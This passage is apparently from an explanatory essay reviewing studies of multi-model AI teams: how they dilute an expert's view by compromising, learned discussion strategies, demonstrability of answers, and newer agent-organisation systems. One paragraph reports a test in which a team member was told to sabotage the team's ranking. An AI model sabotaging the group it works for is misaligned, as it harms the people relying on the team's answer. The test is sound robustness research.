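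The instructions can't have been too vague, because they told the team to adopt the expert's whole ranking, change it only for a clear reason and avoid averaging. The researchers then used a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that work best. For the Moon task, it settled on a prompt that told the agents to copy the expert's ranking by default. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6. A team that followed this prompt exactly would nearly always have matched the expert, so some of the remaining gap is a failure to follow instructions. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024, and newer models may be better at this.

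### Where the 41% comes from

The researchers also tested teams of different models, some of them much stronger, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Here the expert on each question was a member that had answered it correctly, not one the researchers had planted, so the expert changed from one question to the next.

| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best member | Perfect selector |
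|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

The paper's own results don't support its conclusion that teams fall short by 6.3% to 41.1% "even when told who the expert is". Both figures compare the perfect selector with a team that didn't know who the expert was. The 41.1% is the relative gap between 28% and 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, and the 6.3% is the corresponding gap on MMLU Pro.

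The same teams were at most 2 points behind their best member on four benchmarks, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions. They did clearly worse only on MATH-500, by 10.5 points. When the researchers named the expert, the teams beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks.

These results also weaken the claim that using the expert is the main difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap to the perfect selector, so finding the expert was the larger problem there. Naming the expert closed about two fifths of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam and none of it on MMLU Pro.

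In real use, however, nobody could name the expert, because picking the member who is right about a question requires knowing the answer. On SimpleQA, the optimised prompt even told the team that the expert's first answer was known to be correct. The teams' 60% there therefore mostly measures how readily they defer to the expert, and it is still slightly below the perfect selector's score.

### Splitting the difference

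To find out why teams wasted their experts on the ranking tasks, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, label what members did in 30 conversations per task. Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with 94% of its labels.

Teams tended to do worse relative to their expert when members more frequently proposed a middle position, with correlations of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the election task. They tended to do better when members deferred to the expert more frequently, and worse when the expert gave way to the others. The pattern was similar on the yacht task but not statistically significant.

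In one Moon conversation, the expert refused to move a portable heating unit up the list, explaining that the crew would be on the light side of the Moon and that spacesuits regulate temperature. Another member praised these points but still proposed eighth place as a compromise.

Compromise makes sense when people want different things, but on a question of fact it moves the answer away from whoever is right. Suppose an expert correctly ranks an item 13th and everyone else ranks it 5th. If the members average their rankings, a pair ranks it 9th, a team of four 7th and a team of eight 6th, because each added member reduces the expert's influence.

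The researchers call this expertise dilution. In teams of two, four and eight, the gap between team and expert grew with team size on all three tasks, whether or not the team knew who the expert was (correlations of 0.32 to 0.59). Each team had only one expert, so larger teams had more uninformed members. This is a good reason not to add members who know less, but it doesn't show that adding a second expert would do harm.

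Averaging also limits the damage a saboteur can do. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's error hardly rose. In the example, if three members correctly put an item 5th and a saboteur puts it 15th, the average is 7.5, only 2.5 places off. Averaging dilutes the view of anyone who disagrees with the rest, whether expert or saboteur. The researchers ran only three conversations for each set-up, and none of these teams contained an expert, so the test doesn't show whether a team can resist a saboteur and listen to an expert at the same time.

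Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them compromise, but they didn't compare trained models with untrained ones. The correlations also don't prove that compromise caused the errors, because members may have compromised more on problems where they disagreed more at the start, and such problems would be harder for the team anyway.

### Learning how to hold a discussion

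The September study let teams work out their own rules for discussion. A strategy is a list of conversational phases that sets who takes part in each phase, how many rounds they talk, what they should do and who sees the result. It can also give members lasting roles, such as auditor. It contains nothing about any particular problem.

The researchers trained two teams of three models. For mathematics and physics, they trained o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 on 15 problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest. For knowledge and logic, they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 on 25 questions from GPQA Diamond.

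1. The team starts with an ordinary discussion. Each member solves the problem alone, they exchange views for two rounds, and they vote.
2. The member with the best score on the training problems reads the transcripts and results and proposes up to three changed strategies. The team tries them on the same problem. This happens six times for each training problem.
3. If a strategy solves its problem, the team tries it on five other training problems to see whether it works more generally.
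4. A separate copy of the same model throws out any strategy that contains answers or facts from the training problems.
5. The researchers choose up to ten strategies that together solve as many of the training problems as possible, and don't change them again.

Some of the strategies guard against the faults of the February teams. One makes a member look for a flaw whenever the team agrees. A second has the other two members recalculate any step DeepSeek-V3 disputes, with DeepSeek out of the conversation, because DeepSeek sometimes caught cases the others had overlooked but also made mistakes. In a third, a final auditor brings back well-supported claims that the team dropped while reaching agreement.

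On a new problem, the team holds ten separate discussions, one for each strategy. Each discussion produces an answer with a short written argument. The member that led the learning then judges all ten arguments without trying to solve the problem itself. It can reject an argument only by naming a specific defect, such as a wrong calculation or a missing case. If several arguments have no defect, it picks the most common answer among them.

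### How the trained teams did

The researchers tested the mathematics team on held-out problems from AIME 2024, two later years of AIME, another contest (HMMT 2026) and a set of physics questions. They tested the knowledge team on new GPQA questions, MMLU-Pro and a set of logic puzzles.

| Who answers | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best member | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| Untrained team, one discussion and a vote | 54.1% | 69.6% |
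| Three copies of one model, trained strategies | 56.0% | 70.9% |
| One model with about the team's budget | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect selector | 59.0% | 79.6% |
| Trained team | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| Right answer among the ten | 75.2% | 87.9% |

The model with the matched budget worked through every role and phase of every strategy by itself, and the trained team beat it by 8 points in mathematics and physics. The team also beat three copies of o3-mini using the same strategies by nearly 11 points, so the gain depended on having different models. This fits the idea behind the Hong–Page model that members help one another most when they get stuck in different places.

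The gain was uneven. On AIME 2025, the team scored 60.8% and the single model 43.3%, but on HMMT they tied at 39.4%. The contests are also short. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the team's 13.4-point lead over the perfect selector on AIME 2026 is about four problems. On knowledge and logic, the team led the single model by only 0.7 points, too little to justify building a team.

Some of the trained team's advantage over the perfect selector may come from having more tries, rather than from interaction producing answers no member had. The team had ten discussions with three members in each, while the selector chose among only three answers, one from each member. Giving the selector as many separate answers as the team produced would have settled this, but the researchers didn't run that comparison. The single model with the matched budget had about as many tries as the team and did worse,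 which is evidence that the discussions contributed something, though it also had no other models to draw on.

It is unclear how much the training contributed, for a similar reason. The untrained team held one discussion per problem, while the trained team held ten and had a judge. The untrained team might also have beaten 54.1% with ten discussions and the same judge.

### A contest problem that all three got wrong

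On the sixth problem of HMMT 2026, discussion led to an answer that none of the three models started with. The problem begins with the numbers from 1 to 2,100 and repeatedly replaces two of them with their greatest common divisor and least common multiple. The question is how many divisors the 2,026th smallest number has at the end. All three models got it wrong alone.

In the discussion, o3-mini supplied the main idea, which was to write every number as a product of primes and count how many times each prime appears in it. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3 and 18 is 2 × 3 × 3. Replacing them with 6 and 36 still leaves one number with a single 2 and one with two 2s, and the same goes for the 3s. The operation only moves these counts around. At the end, the smallest counts of every prime are in the smallest number and the largest counts are in the largest number.

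To find how many factors of 2 the 2,026th number has, you sort all 2,100 numbers by how many factors of 2 they have and look at the 2,026th. There are 1,050 numbers with none, 525 with one, 263 with two, 131 with three and 66 with four. The first four groups total 1,969 and all five total 2,035, so the 2,026th number has four factors of 2. The same method gives three factors of 3, two of 5, and one each of 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23.

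The number of divisors is found by adding 1 to the number of times each prime appears and multiplying the results. This gives 5 × 4 × 3, multiplied by 2 for every prime that appears once. o3-mini counted five such primes, which would give 1,920. DeepSeek-V3 pointed out that there are six, which gives 3,840. Claude Sonnet 4 confirmed the counts of 2s, 3s and 5s by recounting, and o3-mini wrote up the right answer.

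The team worked as intended here, since one model had the method, another found the mistake and a third checked the work. But o3-mini had done all the difficult reasoning and miscounted a list of six primes, so it might well have got the answer by trying again. HMMT is also the contest where the single model with the team's budget did as well as the team.

### Having the right answer and picking it

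On knowledge and logic, at least one of the team's ten answers was right for 87.9% of the questions, but the judge chose a right answer for only 72.8%. On about 15% of the questions, therefore, the team had found a right answer but the judge chose a wrong one.

The 87.9% is less impressive than it looks because most of these questions are multiple choice. Ten blind guesses among four options would include the right one 94% of the time, the same as the team's figure on GPQA. The team was not guessing blindly, since the judge's choice there was right 80% of the time, but some of the right answers among the ten probably came from bad reasoning that landed on the right letter. A judge who reads the argument should reject those. Luck contributes almost nothing on AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

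When a right answer was among the ten, the judge picked one about 89% of the time in mathematics and physics, compared with 83% in knowledge and logic.

The relevant property is demonstrability, or how easily people can recognise correct reasoning. It also made the letters-to-numbers puzzle well suited to groups. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis studied demonstrability in 1986.

For example, an AIME 2026 problem asks about sequences that start at 4, change by the same amount at each step and reach 24. Two members answered 32 because they had included sequences that go down, while Claude Sonnet 4 answered 178. Claude pointed out that a sequence that starts at 4 and falls by 1 each time never reaches 24. The others could see this without having to trust Claude, and both changed their answers to 178. A vote before the discussion would have chosen 32. On the Moon task, the expert had reasons too,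 but a member who thinks a heater sounds more important has no quick way to find out that it isn't.

The members must also be able to follow the reasoning. The February teams fell furthest behind their best member in mathematics, even though answers there should be easy to check. The mathematics team had GPT-4o-mini, which solved 73.5% of the problems alone, and two models that solved fewer than 40%. Weak members who can't follow a correct argument may outvote the one who made it.

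### Eight benchmarks

Pappu and colleagues tried to measure demonstrability. They showed ten models from outside the teams one right and one wrong argument that a team had produced for the same problem, and recorded how often the models picked the right one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Benchmark | Demonstrability | Team's gain over its best member, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 0.687 | 29.0 |
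| AIME 2025 | 0.559 | 20.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.550 | 20.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.537 | 10.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.534 | 7.3 |
| HMMT 2026 | 0.519 | 13.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.517 | 2.7 |
| Physics questions | 0.423 | 6.1 |

The benchmarks rank in nearly the same order in both columns. The rank correlation is 0.90, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. It stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when the researchers leave out any one benchmark.

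That correlation is strong, but it rests on eight benchmarks, and three of them are the same contest in different years. Those three rank highest in both columns. Counting them as one benchmark leaves six, with a correlation of 0.77, which would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Seven of the eight scores are within 0.08 of the score for guessing, and on physics the panel preferred the wrong argument more often than the right one. The panel consisted of small or old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, which may not understand arguments that a better judge could check easily. The measure therefore depends on the judges as well as the task.

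The benchmarks also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. The best member already scored 79.7% on MMLU-Pro, so no team could have gained 29 points there.

I would still bet on demonstrability, mainly because of the human evidence. Having a verifiable answer was also the best predictor of group performance in the comparison of twenty tasks, which was a different kind of experiment. The results on the eight benchmarks are consistent with this but add little evidence. Pappu and colleagues suggest a better test, making the reasoning on the same task easier to check and seeing whether the team improves.

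### Stronger models and harder problems

The September researchers chose older models because stronger ones solve nearly everything on several of these benchmarks, leaving a team almost no room to improve on them. Testing the strongest models requires harder problems.

In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 research-level problems, the hardest in the ArXivMath set. Agents working independently solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%.

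The phases address the tendency of agents who work together to settle on the same idea too soon. The researchers describe such agents as stuck in an "idea basin". Agents who work separately avoid influencing one another, but they can't check or build on one another's work. The phased organisation combines the two approaches by exploring alternative lines of reasoning and then having a team check each promising answer. Producing different ideas and deciding which are right are the two jobs that the September study measured separately.

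The percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems. Either five-problem difference could be luck, but the difference between 8 and 18 is unlikely to be.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the organisation and how much from extra computation. Solve rates don't account for computation, and exploring several ideas and then having a team check each promising one probably uses a lot of it. If a single attempt succeeded 35% of the time on every problem, at least one of two attempts would succeed 58% of the time and at least one of four 82%, close to the study's 57% and 78%. Extra attempts help less than this in practice, but without equal budgets, the results can't show that the phases work better than more attempts.

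Lattimer and colleagues also tested different structures with the same number of agents. On ProgramLab, a programming benchmark, ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 points, and which one was better depended on the task.

*Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) did use equal budgets, but its method involves no discussion. It makes several copies of an agent, each of which keeps the files the agent has produced but starts with an empty conversation. After a fixed time, the work continues from the copy with the highest score. On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this improved the average score by 66% over a single run and by 44% over the best of several separate runs. Much of the benefit of escaping an idea basin may therefore be available without a team. Similarly, restarting a single programming agent with an empty conversation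 sped up its early progress.

The method needs a reliable score to tell which copy is ahead. For formal proofs, a computer can provide the check. *Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) uses agents that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. The difficulty is deciding what to do when a proof fails. An agent that can't prove a step reports why, and a coordinator that sees the whole proof can then give it a hint, correct a false statement or abandon that part of the plan. With Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 34 of 48 research-level theorems, while Anthropic's own programming agent proved 19 with the same model. The difference is large, but here too it matters how much computation each system used.

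Communication can help when agents have a clear measure of progress. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working independently, although even the largest teams solved no more than about 8%. Another task was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that shared their work got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four working separately and 2,461 for the best human solution. Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when computation is limited or when there is no clear way to measure progress.
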